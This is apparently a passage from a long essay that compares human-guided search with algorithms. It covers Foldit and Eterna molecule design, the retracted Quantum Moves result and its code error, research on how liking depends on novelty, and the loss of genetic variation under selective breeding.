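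Cooper and colleagues could identify forms that lay on the way to the solution and that Rosetta discarded because of their scores. The stepping-stone argument usually lacks such evidence. In the row of six points, Rosetta reached C and went back to B, while the player continued through D in the hope of finding F.

The player and Rosetta used the same score at different times. Rosetta used it during the search to decide which structures to keep. Foldit ranks players by the best structure they reach, so a player can spend an hour on low-scoring structures without penalty, much as users of the maze program could breed from a robot that was heading away from the exit.

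However, only 8 per cent of players managed the swap. The published trace is also the winner's, so it omits players who unravelled the protein and could not put it back together. The evidence shows only that some players can tell when a loss is worth taking.

Some players were also good at choosing a starting model. The puzzle for 2kky offered ten Rosetta models, and players picked the one closest to the native structure and improved it. Rosetta could not get as close when given the same ten.

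Players had more trouble when the puzzle gave them only an unfolded chain, as with 2ki0, although the game's tools were good enough to reach the native structure. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports a similar limit from a later puzzle. Players starting from computer-predicted models could not get near the native structure, but they reached it when they also had a density map, a blurred three-dimensional picture of the molecule from an electron microscope. Human judgement seems to work best when players have visual information to guide it.

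### Designing new molecules

Foldit later added a second task, in which players design a new protein instead of working out the shape of an existing one. This is a much larger search. According to *Protein engineering*, a chain of 100 amino acids has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, and evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of them.

*Recent advances in de novo protein design* summarises the main test of this version. Players started from an unfolded chain, bent it into a shape of their own and then chose amino acids to hold it. They produced more than ten million models. Foldit's developers made 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56 (38 per cent) folded properly as single molecules. The developers worked out the structures of four, which closely matched the players' designs.

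The computer's score alone could not have established this, because a design can score well and still fail to fold. But the 38 per cent applies only to designs that the developers selected from millions, so it depends on their choices as well as the players' skill. We also cannot tell from it what an automated method would have achieved with the same number of laboratory tests.

Eterna gives players the corresponding task for RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit called nucleotides. *Power to the people* (Rowles, 2013) describes a typical round, in which players see a target shape and a string made only of adenine, one of the four. They change some of the adenines to other nucleotides until the string should fold into the target. Rowles thought players seemed to do this better than complex algorithms.

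*Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning* describes an early algorithm, RNAInverse, which changes one or two nucleotides at random and accepts the change if the predicted shape moves closer to the target. Its weakness is that it uses the same rule that leaves a search stuck at B in the row of six points.

Eterna's players and puzzles also exposed a gap in how researchers had tested their design software. According to *EternaBrain*, developers had typically tried earlier programs on simple structures, without the symmetries and sizes that biotechnology needs. Researchers have since used a set of the puzzles, Eterna100, as a standard benchmark. *DesiRNA* describes its targets as 12 to 400 nucleotides long, many with features known to trouble software, such as short stems and zigzags. The community therefore widened the range of problems as well as the range of answers. But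 because the benchmark was built partly from known weaknesses of software, it will exaggerate how far people are ahead in general.

Laboratory testing matters more for the question of narrowing. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* explains that volunteers in earlier projects competed for a limited number of places in a slow experimental process. Somebody had to decide which designs were worth making, so an odd design could be rejected before anyone knew whether it worked. In the newer system, players submitted thousands to tens of thousands of designs for RNA sensors, molecules that respond to the presence of another molecule, and researchers made and tested them in bulk. The best came close to the limit set by thermodynamics. Testing on this scale can show that a design works even when it looks wrong to most people, and players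 can learn from the results. A later Eterna project, described in *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs*, converted the laboratory results into scores from 0 to 100 and gave the community summaries of the experiments.

### Quantum Moves and the minus sign

Quantum Moves turns a problem from quantum computing into a game. A laser beam called an optical tweezer holds a single atom, and the player moves a second tweezer across to fetch the atom and carry it to a target. The game draws the atom as a liquid, which the player has to bring home quickly without spilling. Success depends on the fidelity:

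$$F = |\langle \psi_{\mathrm{tgt}} \mid \psi(T) \rangle|^2$$

Here $\psi(T)$ is the atom's state at the end of the allotted time $T$, and $\psi_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the state the researchers want. $F$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The task is easy when $T$ is long, so the researchers looked for the shortest $T$ at which $F$ could still reach 0.999.

The Quantum Moves developers had hoped for the kind of judgement that Foldit players showed. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) proposes that people would mostly optimise rationally but sometimes make "leaps of intuition", whereas an algorithm's random jumps help only occasionally. After more than 300,000 plays, the paper's preliminary analysis suggested that people did better than the computer on many of the problems.

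In *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (*Nature*, 2016), Sørensen and colleagues reported that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". Their best algorithm, KASS, had done badly after 740 million steps of computation. They also sorted the players' solutions into two strategies and used these to build a better algorithm.

Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, solved the problem with a very simple method. It divides the time into, say, 40 steps and gives the tweezer a random position at each one. It then picks one step at random, tries all 128 allowed positions for it with the others fixed, and keeps the best. It repeats this for the other steps until no single change improves the result. Most runs settled after about four passes through the 40 steps, and each pass took a few seconds on a laptop.

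This method gets stuck easily because it accepts only improvements, but the places where it gets stuck are nearly all equally good. At one short duration, 100 random starts ended in different paths with fidelities between 0.5311 and 0.5364. Unlike with the swapped strand, a search for the atom's path therefore gains little from accepting worse scores along the way.

Sels also calculated from classical mechanics alone how fast a tweezer can accelerate before the atom escapes, and the answer agreed with the computed speed limit. Quantum effects hardly mattered, so players' everyday sense of how to carry a liquid without spilling it was correct, which may be why they did so well.

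Grønlund (2019), in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves*, repeated Sels's experiments and added two other standard algorithms. All three beat every player by a wide margin. One of them was based on the same textbook method as KASS, which made KASS's failure puzzling. Grønlund asked the original researchers for their code, but two of them responded by disputing the findings.

The code arrived almost half a year after the request. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, found a single wrong sign. The program describes the tweezer by

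$$f(p,A) = A\,e^{-32(x-p)^2}$$

where $p$ is the tweezer's position, $A$ its strength and $x$ a point in space. To decide whether to raise or lower $A$, the program needs to know how $f$ changes with $A$, which is $e^{-32(x-p)^2}$. The code had a minus sign in front of this. The program therefore adjusted the strength in the wrong direction every time, until the tweezer was practically switched off and could not carry anything. With only that sign corrected, and using just 50 of the original random starting points, the program did better than all the players.

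Sørensen and colleagues had improved the players' solutions with a different version of the program, which barely changed the tweezer's strength, so the error did little harm. Grønlund concludes that the players did better because they had turned the tweezer on.

Another of Grønlund's findings bears more directly than the well-known retraction on whether players widen a search. In one of the two strategies credited to the players, the tweezer stops just short of the atom and returns. In the other, it goes past the atom before turning back. When Grønlund plotted the players' original paths, all but one followed the first strategy, and the exception used a tweezer so weak that the path's fidelity was almost zero. The second strategy appeared only after the faulty program had reworked the paths. The program could not strengthen weak tweezers, so it compensated by changing where they went. Standard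 algorithms found both strategies from random starts.

In Quantum Moves, many players explored less than a simple algorithm did. Grønlund suspects that the design of the game, or the way it taught people to play, led them all to the same idea.

*Nature* retracted the article on 22 July 2020 at its authors' request. An editor's note on Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* quotes the retraction, which attributes the problem to an error in the computer code and says that the quantitative results "are not valid". In ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, the team behind the game writes that the corrected algorithm performed roughly as well as players and computer combined. Grønlund's assessment of the players is harsher, partly because it compares the algorithm with their own solutions before a computer had improved them. Neither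 comparison shows an advantage for the players. ScienceAtHome also concedes that the problem was not computationally complex and that the game had not steered players towards its hardest part.

### Players' paths as starting points

The team had released a second game in December 2018, a year before Grønlund found the error. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues used this game and newly written code to compare players' paths with random ones on three problems. They ran the same algorithms using both kinds of path as starting points (*Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, 2020).

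The first was the original atom-carrying task, where a standard method called GRAPE did much better starting from players' paths than from random ones. From finely detailed random paths, it found only the slower of two strategies. The faster one begins by placing the movable tweezer behind the atom and pulling the atom away from the target. This seems to waste time, but the fixed tweezer then helps fling the atom back. At one duration, GRAPE found this strategy from about 13 per cent of players' paths. When Jensen and colleagues made the random paths coarser, with only a few different positions each, GRAPE found it from at most 3.5 per cent of them.

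They attribute part of this simply to the smoothness of hand movements. To begin the backward pull, a path has to stay behind the atom for about 29 tiny time steps in a row. If each position is drawn independently, with a one in four chance of being behind the atom, the odds of this are about six in a billion billion. A person moving a mouse stays there without trying, because a hand cannot jump around that fast. The coarser random paths were meant to test this explanation, and the players' paths still did better, so smoothness in that crude form is not the whole reason. But Jensen and colleagues expect that random paths made of straight sloping lines would probably find the faster strategy too. Sels's method found both strategies from random starts without any help.

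The second problem, splitting a cloud of very cold atoms in two, was easy. About 11 per cent of GRAPE runs that started from players' paths ended below a fidelity of about 0.9, compared with 18 per cent of those that started from random paths. On the third problem, shaking such a cloud into a higher energy state, players' paths led to better solutions at some durations and random paths at others. The shortest duration that reached a fidelity of 0.99 was 0.939 milliseconds from random paths and 0.969 milliseconds from players' paths. Sels's method, which did very well on the first problem, did worse on the second and failed on the third.

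Starting GRAPE from players' paths was the only method that came close to the best results on all three problems. This is a much smaller claim than the one in *Nature*, and it concerns reliability more than variety. Jensen and colleagues also recommend collecting starting points that rest on assumptions as different as possible, because solutions found from one kind of starting point may not reveal what other kinds would find. People can supply some of these starting points, as long as they do not all think alike.

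### Did the crowd do it?

Having more players helps when success is rare and they work independently. If each player has an 8 per cent chance of swapping the strands in 2kpo, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57 per cent with ten players and 98 per cent with 50. A crowd can therefore solve a puzzle that most of its members cannot. But the paths in the first Quantum Moves show that extra players add nothing new if everyone makes the same move.

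Foldit's players worked in different ways. Cooper and colleagues recorded how often the top players used each tool and found that each player had a distinct mix, which stayed similar across puzzle types. Within teams, some players specialised in the early stages of a puzzle and others in refining the end result. These are differences in method, however, and two people can use different tools and arrive at the same structure.

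Foldit also lets players share solutions within a group, exchange tips and save sequences of moves as "recipes" that run automatically. Cooper and colleagues report that sharing solutions helped group members catch up with the leaders, and that groups seemed to play more when their rivals found new structures, so competition may have increased effort. Sharing could widen the search by giving players new tools, such as recipes. It could also narrow the search if a team copies its leader's structure and abandons its other starting points, as the AI agents did when they kept returning to soda cans. To measure the effect, researchers could give two groups the same puzzle, switch off sharing for one, and count how many different structures each explored.

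Jensen and colleagues contrast Foldit, where a small share of highly practised players make the scientific contributions, with their own game, where even the average player's path was a better starting point than a random one. They attribute these better starting points to common sense. Because people share common sense, it is likely to improve the average attempt more than it widens the range of attempts. Solving the strand swap in Foldit took something closer to expertise, which few players had.

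### What software does now

Automation has taken over part of this work. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* describes 58 later Foldit puzzles, each with about 80,000 submitted solutions. Most of the winners the researchers asked had combined hand-fitting with automated tools, but some top solutions used only scripts and automated tools. Foldit now concentrates on design, according to Baker. It also has a mode for drug-like molecules, and *Drugit* reports that players suggested several thousand of them in ten rounds. An expert panel helped select the candidates, and a crystal structure confirmed that one of them attaches to its target protein as its player had intended.

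The bigger change came in 2021, when programs such as AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Peñas-Utrilla and Marcos (2022), in *Identifying well-folded de novo proteins in the new era*, looked for ways to use such programs to pick promising designs before making them in a laboratory, drawing on data from 518 designed single proteins and 2,112 designed to bind to a toxin. *AlphaDesign* describes a program that generates new proteins by maximising AlphaFold's measure of confidence in its prediction. RNA design is moving the same way. The deep-learning method *gRNAde* supplied 20 designs for each of ten RNA shapes in an Eterna round open to both researchers and players.

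These methods bring back a fixed score, which a computer can apply far more often than any crowd of players. AlphaFold learned from already solved structures, so its confidence may be highest for proteins that resemble them. A search that maximises this confidence could then drift towards familiar shapes, even though no person's taste is involved. AlphaDesign checks its designs with a second prediction program, ESMfold. That should catch designs that exploit a quirk of AlphaFold, but it would not help much if both programs are biased towards familiar proteins.

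## How liking depends on novelty

A search that follows people's preferences will stay close to where it started if they mostly like what they already know, and move away if they like what is new. Unlike players of Foldit and Quantum Moves, Picbreeder's visitors chose what they liked, but the site's records don't show how much novelty they wanted. Psychologists have studied how liking depends on novelty for more than a century, using pictures and music, and have most often concluded that people like a moderate amount.

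### Berlyne's curve

In the early 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking rises with novelty up to a point, then falls. He thought complexity, uncertainty and conflict work the same way, because all four arouse the viewer or listener, and moderate arousal is the most pleasant. Wilhelm Wundt had linked pleasure to moderate arousal in 1874, so psychologists also call this inverted U the "Wundt effect."

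Berlyne explained the shape by two systems in the brain. One produces pleasure and responds early, while the other produces displeasure and needs more arousal to set it off. A formula with two S-shaped terms behaves in this way:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-0.3)}}-\frac{1.2}{1+e^{-10(x-0.7)}}$$

Here $L$ is liking and $x$ is novelty, from 0 for something completely familiar to 1 for something unlike anything the person knows. The numbers are invented for illustration. The reward term reaches half its full height at $x = 0.3$ and the aversion term at $x = 0.7$. The factor of 1.2 makes aversion outweigh reward when novelty is high enough.

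| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Aversion | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Liking | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.38 | −0.06 |

Liking peaks just below 0.5. Berlyne's theory doesn't specify where the peak should be, which makes it hard to refute. Liking would rise with complexity in a study that used only dull melodies and fall in one that used only difficult melodies, and either result could be counted as part of the curve.

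### How well the curve fits music

In the main review of the evidence, *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) sorted 57 studies from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with the inverted-U curve, five mixed and two incompatible. But they counted a study as compatible even if it showed only part of the curve. Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, count only 15 studies in the review that show the full effect. The rest of the 50 would look much the same if liking simply rose or fell with complexity.

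Gold and colleagues tried to cover the whole range from predictable to surprising melodies. They played 43 listeners 55 melodies from real pieces, each about 30 seconds long, and asked them to rate how much they liked each one from 1 to 7. A program trained on 903 folk songs and Bach chorales estimated the probability $p$ of every note given the notes before it. The surprise of a note is $-\log_2 p$, so a note with a one in two chance has 1 bit of surprise and one with a one in 32 chance has 5.

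The average listener's liking changed with surprise roughly as

$$-0.21z-0.09z^2$$

where $z$ is a melody's average surprise, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all the melodies. This has its maximum at $z=-0.21/(2\times0.09)$, or about −1.2. Listeners therefore liked melodies that were clearly more predictable than average, and the rising part of the curve was short. The bend also added little to the fit. The curved model explained 26.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, and a straight line explained 25.3 per cent.

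A second experiment, with 27 new listeners and 12 of the melodies, gave a more symmetrical curve that peaked at about average surprise. The curve bent downwards for 31 of the 43 people in the first experiment and 23 of the 27 in the second. If liking had no bend, about half of the curves would bend downwards by chance. The evidence for a peak is fairly good, but its position moved when the set of melodies changed. Gold and colleagues also excluded three volunteers who listed jazz or atonal music among their favourites, because the program had learned only from conventional Western tunes. People with those tastes may well enjoy more surprise than the participants did.

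Other experiments also find a peak in liking but disagree about what shifts it. Berlyne held that sources of arousal add up, so people should want less surprise in music that already keeps them uncertain about what comes next. Gold and colleagues found some evidence of this, as did Cheung and colleagues, whose work is described in *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*. Cheung's team modelled about 80,000 chords from pop songs and found that listeners most enjoyed an unsurprising chord in an uncertain passage or a surprising chord in a predictable one. But in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences* (2025), Mas-Herrero and colleagues asked two large samples of people to choose between melodies and found that they preferred larger surprises in the more uncertain melodies.

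People's ratings may also differ from their behavior. In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) put 32 people in a circle with three floor mats and told them only to explore it. Standing on two of the mats started a sequence of tones, and the third mat was silent. Visits lasted 6.28 seconds on average for patterns that changed now and then, 6.12 for random tones, 5.86 for silence and 5.50 for a pattern that never changed. People therefore stayed longest with the moderately complex patterns, but by less than a fifth of a second over random tones. Twelve budgerigars, given perches instead of mats, spent about 109 seconds per visit with the changing patterns, 94 with the fixed one and 79 with the random one. They stayed longest, 129 seconds, with silence, so the changing patterns may only have bothered them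 less than the other sounds did.

### Growing used to things

Repetition makes a thing less novel, which moves it left in the table. Liking for a strange melody that starts at a novelty of 0.9 rises from −0.06 to 0.74 as the melody becomes half familiar, then falls again as novelty approaches 0.1. Psychologists call this rise the mere exposure effect, after Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to like things they have encountered often. Hargreaves (1984) treats the effect as part of a larger inverted U, which appears when researchers test a wide enough range of familiarity.

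The largest body of evidence comes from *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017), which combined 268 curves from 81 articles. It found that liking rose with repeated exposure and then fell for things people saw, but not for things they heard.

Studies of music conflict on whether repetition increases liking. Chmiel and Schubert, in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, played five pieces to 94 people ten times each over three weeks, and liking rose steadily with familiarity. When Gold and colleagues played their 12 melodies seven times in a single session, liking fell. Spacing probably explains some of the difference, since three weeks gives listeners time to recover from boredom, but the music and the rating methods also differed. Madison and Schiölde (2017) found that repeated listening increased liking however complex the music was,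 which is evidence against the inverted U unless all their pieces were still on its rising side.

Repetition also has limits when something is very novel or complex. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert report that people kept rating extremely novel or complex music near the bottom of the scale even after repeated exposure. Experience can make moderately strange things pleasant, but some things seem too far outside people's taste for a few more hearings to help.

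### A peak that may belong to nobody

Average liking can peak at medium complexity even if nobody likes medium complexity best. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, showed 30 people 144 computer-generated images made of circles, squares, triangles or hexagons. The average ratings formed an inverted U. But when a program grouped people by their ratings, 20 liked images less the more complex they were, and the other ten liked them more.

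Suppose the 20 people rate a simple, a medium and a complex image 7, 6 and 2 out of nine, and the ten rate them 2, 6 and 7. The averages are 5.3, 6.0 and 3.7, so the medium image scores highest although neither group likes it best. This hump could not appear if liking rose or fell in a straight line with complexity in both groups, because the average of two straight lines is also straight. A search that bred from the image with the highest average rating would choose the medium image and lose the ones each group liked best. The Living Image Project had the same weakness, because visitors with different tastes cancelled out each other's votes.

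A later study, *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019), analyzed ratings by 353 people of 25 song excerpts from genres as different as heavy metal and classical. Even the average ratings showed no hump, as the curved term in the model was not significant. Dividing the listeners into two groups, 190 who preferred the more complex songs and 163 who preferred the simpler ones, described the ratings much better. Those who preferred simpler songs were older, with an average age of 37 compared with 31.

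The grouping method divides people even when their tastes vary gradually, so "two kinds of listener" may be too neat. Güçlütürk and van Lier cite work on fractal-like images that found four patterns, including a real preference for the middle. Some people do seem to like a middle level most, while for others liking only rises or only falls over the range that researchers tested.

Expertise can move the peak in liking towards greater complexity. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* reports an inverted U in both groups, but non-musicians liked chords of low complexity best, while musicians liked low and medium complexity about equally. The formula can represent this by letting aversion set in later. For example, if the aversion term reaches half its height at 0.9 instead of 0.7, the peak moves from about 0.49 to 0.59. But expertise doesn't always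 have this effect. In the first experiment by Gold and colleagues, listeners with better musical skills had narrower preferences and leaned towards the more predictable melodies.

Ratings also depend on which question people are asked. In *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 musical excerpts. As complexity increased, pleasantness ratings fell, liking ratings rose, and beauty ratings rose and then fell. A breeding program could therefore push its designs towards simplicity if it asked users to pick the most pleasant option, but towards complexity if it asked which they liked.

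### The case for typicality

A rival view holds that people like whatever is most typical of its kind, such as the face closest to the average face or the chair most like other chairs. One explanation is that typical things take less mental effort to recognise, and people experience that ease as pleasure. On this view, novelty has no appeal of its own, and liking falls steadily as things become less typical. Gold and colleagues note that many of the studies in Chmiel and Schubert's review suggest a preference for typical or familiar music. People who compare texts to train language models also tend to favour familiar wording.

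The psychologist Colin Martindale was a leading defender of this view. He and his colleagues ran seven experiments testing Berlyne's predictions, including that sources of arousal add up, and found little support for them.

The industrial designer Raymond Loewy combined the two views in a practical rule that a product should be the "most advanced yet acceptable". Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen tested this rule in 2003 with ratings of consumer products. Neither novelty nor typicality predicted liking by itself, but each did when the researchers held the other constant.

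New designs are usually less typical, so the effects of novelty and typicality on liking can cancel out. Suppose a standard chair scores 1 for novelty and 4 for typicality, a very odd chair scores 4 and 1, and people's liking for a chair is the sum of its two scores. Both chairs then total 5, and comparing them would suggest that neither quality matters. A chair that scores 3 on both totals 6, so people like it more. On this account, the best design is new in some respects but still easy to recognise as a chair.

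The view that people like both novelty and typicality explains why studies of only one of them disagree. It also fits Berlyne's hump-shaped curve, in which liking rises with novelty and then falls, because a design far from the usual loses more appeal by being less typical than it gains by being new. For a search, this suggests that people will follow a new form more readily when it keeps something they recognise. Picbreeder's users often gave their pictures names such as "Face" or "Fish", which is at least consistent with this.

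### A judge who tires and a judge who does not

None of these experiments involved a search, so applying their results to one is an inference. In a simple example, forms lie in a row at positions 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on, and a judge knows only the form at 0. A form's novelty is its distance from the nearest form the judge has got used to. The formula gives a score of 0.74 for the form at 0.5 and −0.14 for the form at 1.0, so the search moves to 0.5.

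The search moves on only if the judge gets used to the form at 0.5. Otherwise the scores never change, and that form stays the favourite however long the search runs. If the judge does get used to it, its novelty drops to 0 and its score to 0.05. The form at 1.0 is now 0.5 away from something familiar and scores 0.74, so the search moves there, and later to 1.5. The search ends up far from where it began, even though this judge never likes anything very strange.

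A judge who tires of familiar results resembles novelty search, where a place loses its value once the robots have been there, except that the judge also limits how strange the next step may be. This limit keeps the search from drifting into noise, but it also blocks any stepping stone that takes a large jump to reach. If nobody refits the reward model, it keeps steering the search toward the range of novelty that people liked when they made the original comparisons.

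In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), Martindale based a theory of artistic change on this kind of tiring. Audiences get used to what artists give them, so each generation of artists has to offer something more arousing to hold their attention. Artists first push a style further, then change to a new one when they can do little more with the old. The theory assumes only that people get bored with the familiar, so Martindale could hold it while doubting Berlyne's curve.

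Rob Saunders and John Gero turned the idea into a simulation, *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001). Their "curious agents" breed pictures with an evolutionary program. Each agent uses a small neural network to judge how different a picture is from those it has seen, and converts this novelty into interest with a curve like the one above. The network learns from every picture, so the novelty wears off. Agents send interesting pictures to one another and give credit for those they receive and also find interesting. An agent that preferred much more or much less novelty than the rest received no credit from them. When Saunders and Gero mixed two groups with different preferences, the groups formed separate cliques.

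The simulation shows that boredom and a taste for moderate novelty are enough to keep a community of judges moving on to new pictures, and that judges who disagree can sustain separate lines of pictures. It can't show that people work this way, because Saunders and Gero built both the boredom and the preference curve into the agents. It also doesn't test whether the later pictures are better than the earlier ones.

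The evidence from people is weaker on this point. After seven hearings, Gold and colleagues' listeners liked the melodies less, but the curve kept its shape, and they showed no sign of coming to prefer more surprising ones. They had tired of the particular tunes but not of that level of complexity. A search that such people steer would move to other forms of similar complexity, which adds variety but does not lead steadily towards stranger things. However, the experiment contained less than an hour of music, and Martindale's theory concerns changes over generations. The musicians' tolerance for richer chords may show a slower shift in taste, unless people who already liked such chords were more likely to become musicians.

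Boredom would make a judge who keeps seeing one kind of picture like it less, but a preference for typicality could have the opposite effect. What counts as typical depends on what a person has seen, so the judge may come to regard that kind of picture as normal and like it more. In both cases the judge's criterion changes with experience, but boredom widens the search, while a preference for typicality narrows it further.

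## Selective breeding: quick gains, lost variation and a test with music

The liking curve suggests which form a judge will pick next, but it doesn't show what a search has lost after hundreds of picks. Farmers and plant breeders were choosing parents long before software existed, and geneticists can predict how quickly a population will change under this selection and measure how much variation remains.

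### The gain from one round of selection

Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the standard rule for predicting the result of one round of selection, known as the breeder's equation. In its common form it reads

$$R = i\,h^2\,\sigma$$

Here $R$ is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, and $\sigma$ is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates. The selection intensity $i$ is how many standard deviations the chosen parents lie above the average. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their offspring.

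Suppose 100 chickens weigh 2 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg and a heritability of 0.25, about Hill's figure for chicken body weight. If the breeder keeps the ten heaviest, $i$ is 1.755, the parents average 2.35 kg and their offspring average 2.09 kg. If the breeder keeps the heaviest 50, $i$ is 0.798 and the offspring average 2.04 kg. Keeping ten parents therefore gains 2.2 times as much weight in the first generation as keeping 50.

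### What it costs to keep few parents

A chicken carries two copies of most genes. Heterozygosity is the chance that two copies drawn at random from the population are different versions, or alleles. It falls when there are few parents, because two copies in the offspring are then more likely to come from the same copy in the previous generation. With an effective population size of $N_e$ (the size of an idealised population that would lose variation as fast as the real one), the population loses a fraction $1/(2N_e)$ of its heterozygosity in each generation:

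$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

With an effective population size of $N_e = 50$, a population loses 1 per cent of its remaining heterozygosity each generation and still has about 60 per cent after 50 generations. With $N_e = 10$, it loses 5 per cent each generation, which leaves about 60 per cent after only ten generations and 8 per cent after 50.

The response to selection shrinks along with the variation. If the first generation gains $R_1$, the next gains $R_1(1-1/(2N_e))$, and so on, and the whole series adds up to

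$$R_{\text{total}} = 2N_e R_1$$

The geneticist Alan Robertson derived this limit. According to *The “New Synthesis”*, it holds when a trait depends on very many genes with tiny effects, so that variation declines only through inbreeding. The paper reports that the limit fits observations remarkably well.

The table applies it to the chickens, treating $N_e$ as the number of parents. It gives the total gain in average weight, in kilograms.

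| Parents kept from 100 | 1 generation | 10 generations | 50 generations | 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 1.62 | 1.74 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.58 | 2.53 | 3.99 |

The flock with 50 parents has a limit about 2.3 times higher, but it doesn't overtake the other flock until generation 53. In cattle, where a generation takes several years, that would take longer than a breeder's lifetime. Strict selection probably sacrifices more long-term gain than the table shows, because the best candidates are often siblings, which makes the effective population size smaller than the number of parents.

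Most of the variation in this model disappears by chance. Each gene affects weight so little that selection hardly changes an allele's odds of surviving, and an allele vanishes because the few heavy birds kept for breeding happened not to carry it. A breeder who has never thought about feather colour can lose a rare colour by breeding from only ten heavy birds. The breeder can lose useful forms this way without ever scoring them, whereas in the stepping-stone argument selection discards them because they score badly.

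New mutations keep the limit from being a complete stop. Hill puts their contribution at about 0.1 per cent of heritability per generation. If none of them did any harm, the genetic variance would settle where gains from mutation balance losses from inbreeding, at

$$V_A = 2N_e V_m$$

where $V_m$ is the variance that mutation adds in each generation. For the flock with ten parents this means a heritability of about 2 per cent, and for the flock with 50 parents about 9 per cent. By the breeder's equation, the second flock would then gain weight about twice as fast, indefinitely, although its breeder is less selective. Real populations do not follow this formula closely, since many mutations are harmful.

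### Chickens, cattle and tomatoes

Commercial chickens have lost much of their genetic variation, though mostly not through recent selection. In *Genome-wide assessment of worldwide chicken SNP genetic diversity*, Muir, Wong and colleagues (2008) tested 2,580 birds at 2,551 points where chicken DNA varies by a single letter. Of these birds, 1,440 came from four breeding companies that together supplied about 90 per cent of the world's commercial meat chickens and 40 per cent of its egg layers. The team estimated which alleles the ancestors of all these birds had carried, and found that the commercial lines lacked at least half of them.

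They then considered a single flock bred by crossing all the companies' lines. It would have lost only about 10 per cent of its ancestors' heterozygosity, but it would still lack about half of their alleles. Both figures can be true because most alleles are rare. If an allele makes up one in a hundred copies of a gene, ten parents chosen without regard to it, with 20 copies between them, will all lack it 82 per cent of the time, while average heterozygosity falls by only 5 per cent. A population can therefore keep most of its heterozygosity after losing most of its rare alleles.

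If each company crossed only its own lines, the loss of heterozygosity would be 14 or 15 per cent. Muir and colleagues conclude that intensive modern breeding has added less than five percentage points. Most of the loss occurred because the industry started with few breeds. All commercial white-egg lines, for example, come from the White Leghorn.

Small flocks can lose genetic variation without commercial breeding. *Genome-Wide SNP Analysis Reveals the Population Structure and the Conservation Status* compared 23 local Italian chicken breeds with four commercial stocks and found that the local breeds were generally less diverse. But *Artificial selection footprints in indigenous and commercial chicken genomes* found more rare alleles in five indigenous breeds than in commercial birds or even the wild red junglefowl. A breed's history and population size seem to affect its diversity at least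 as much as intense selection does.

In Holstein dairy cattle, artificial insemination lets one popular bull father calves in many countries. *Copy number variations of the extensively amplified Y-linked genes, HSFY and ZNF280BY* traced the male ancestry of 192 Holstein bulls back to only four founders, all born in the 1960s. One founder had a single descendant in the sample. *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages* found three male lines in Ecuador and reported that lines disappeared faster as artificial insemination and embryo transfer spread.

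These counts exaggerate the loss. A bull that has only daughters ends his male line, but each daughter still carries half of his genes. Hill's estimates, which cover the whole genome, put the effective population size of cattle in the tens of thousands or more after domestication and at about 100 in some modern breeds. A breed of that size loses only 0.5 per cent of its heterozygosity per generation, and Hill notes that diversity within cattle breeds is still at least as high as within human populations.

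Breeding from a few favourites has already done harm, however. Muir and colleagues mention a hereditary immune disease that became common in Holstein cattle because several prominent bulls carried the faulty gene. A calf falls ill only if it inherits the faulty gene from both parents, which is much more likely when both descend from the same carrier bull.

Modern tomatoes have lost some of the flavour that people liked. According to *Comparing the Flavor Characteristics of 71 Tomato (Solanum lycopersicum) Accessions*, they contain less fructose, glucose and citric acid than wild or heirloom varieties, and less of at least 13 of the volatile compounds that give a tomato its smell. Breeders were serving growers, who wanted high yields, disease resistance and a long shelf life. Heavier fruit tends to contain less sugar, so selecting for weight directly worked against flavour. *The dissection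 of tomato flavor* adds that some genes for good flavour were bred out along with unwanted genes that sat close to them on the chromosome.

Human preference steered tomato breeding throughout, but it was the growers' preference, and breeders were not paid for taste. When breeders took more interest in flavour, some of it came back. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* reports that the ratio of sugar to acid in Dutch tomatoes rose significantly over three decades, partly because breeders introduced sweeter cherry tomatoes. It also reports that cultivated tomatoes there became more diverse. Volatile compounds may be easier to restore than sugar. *Natural Genetic Diversity in Tomato Flavor Genes* points out that most of them affect flavour at such tiny concentrations that a plant could make more without a loss of yield.

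### A century of selection in maize

The loss of variation has not brought progress to a halt. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began selecting maize from a single variety for the oil and protein content of its kernels. They kept separate lines for high and low values of each and added no outside seed. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations:

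| | Starting variety | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
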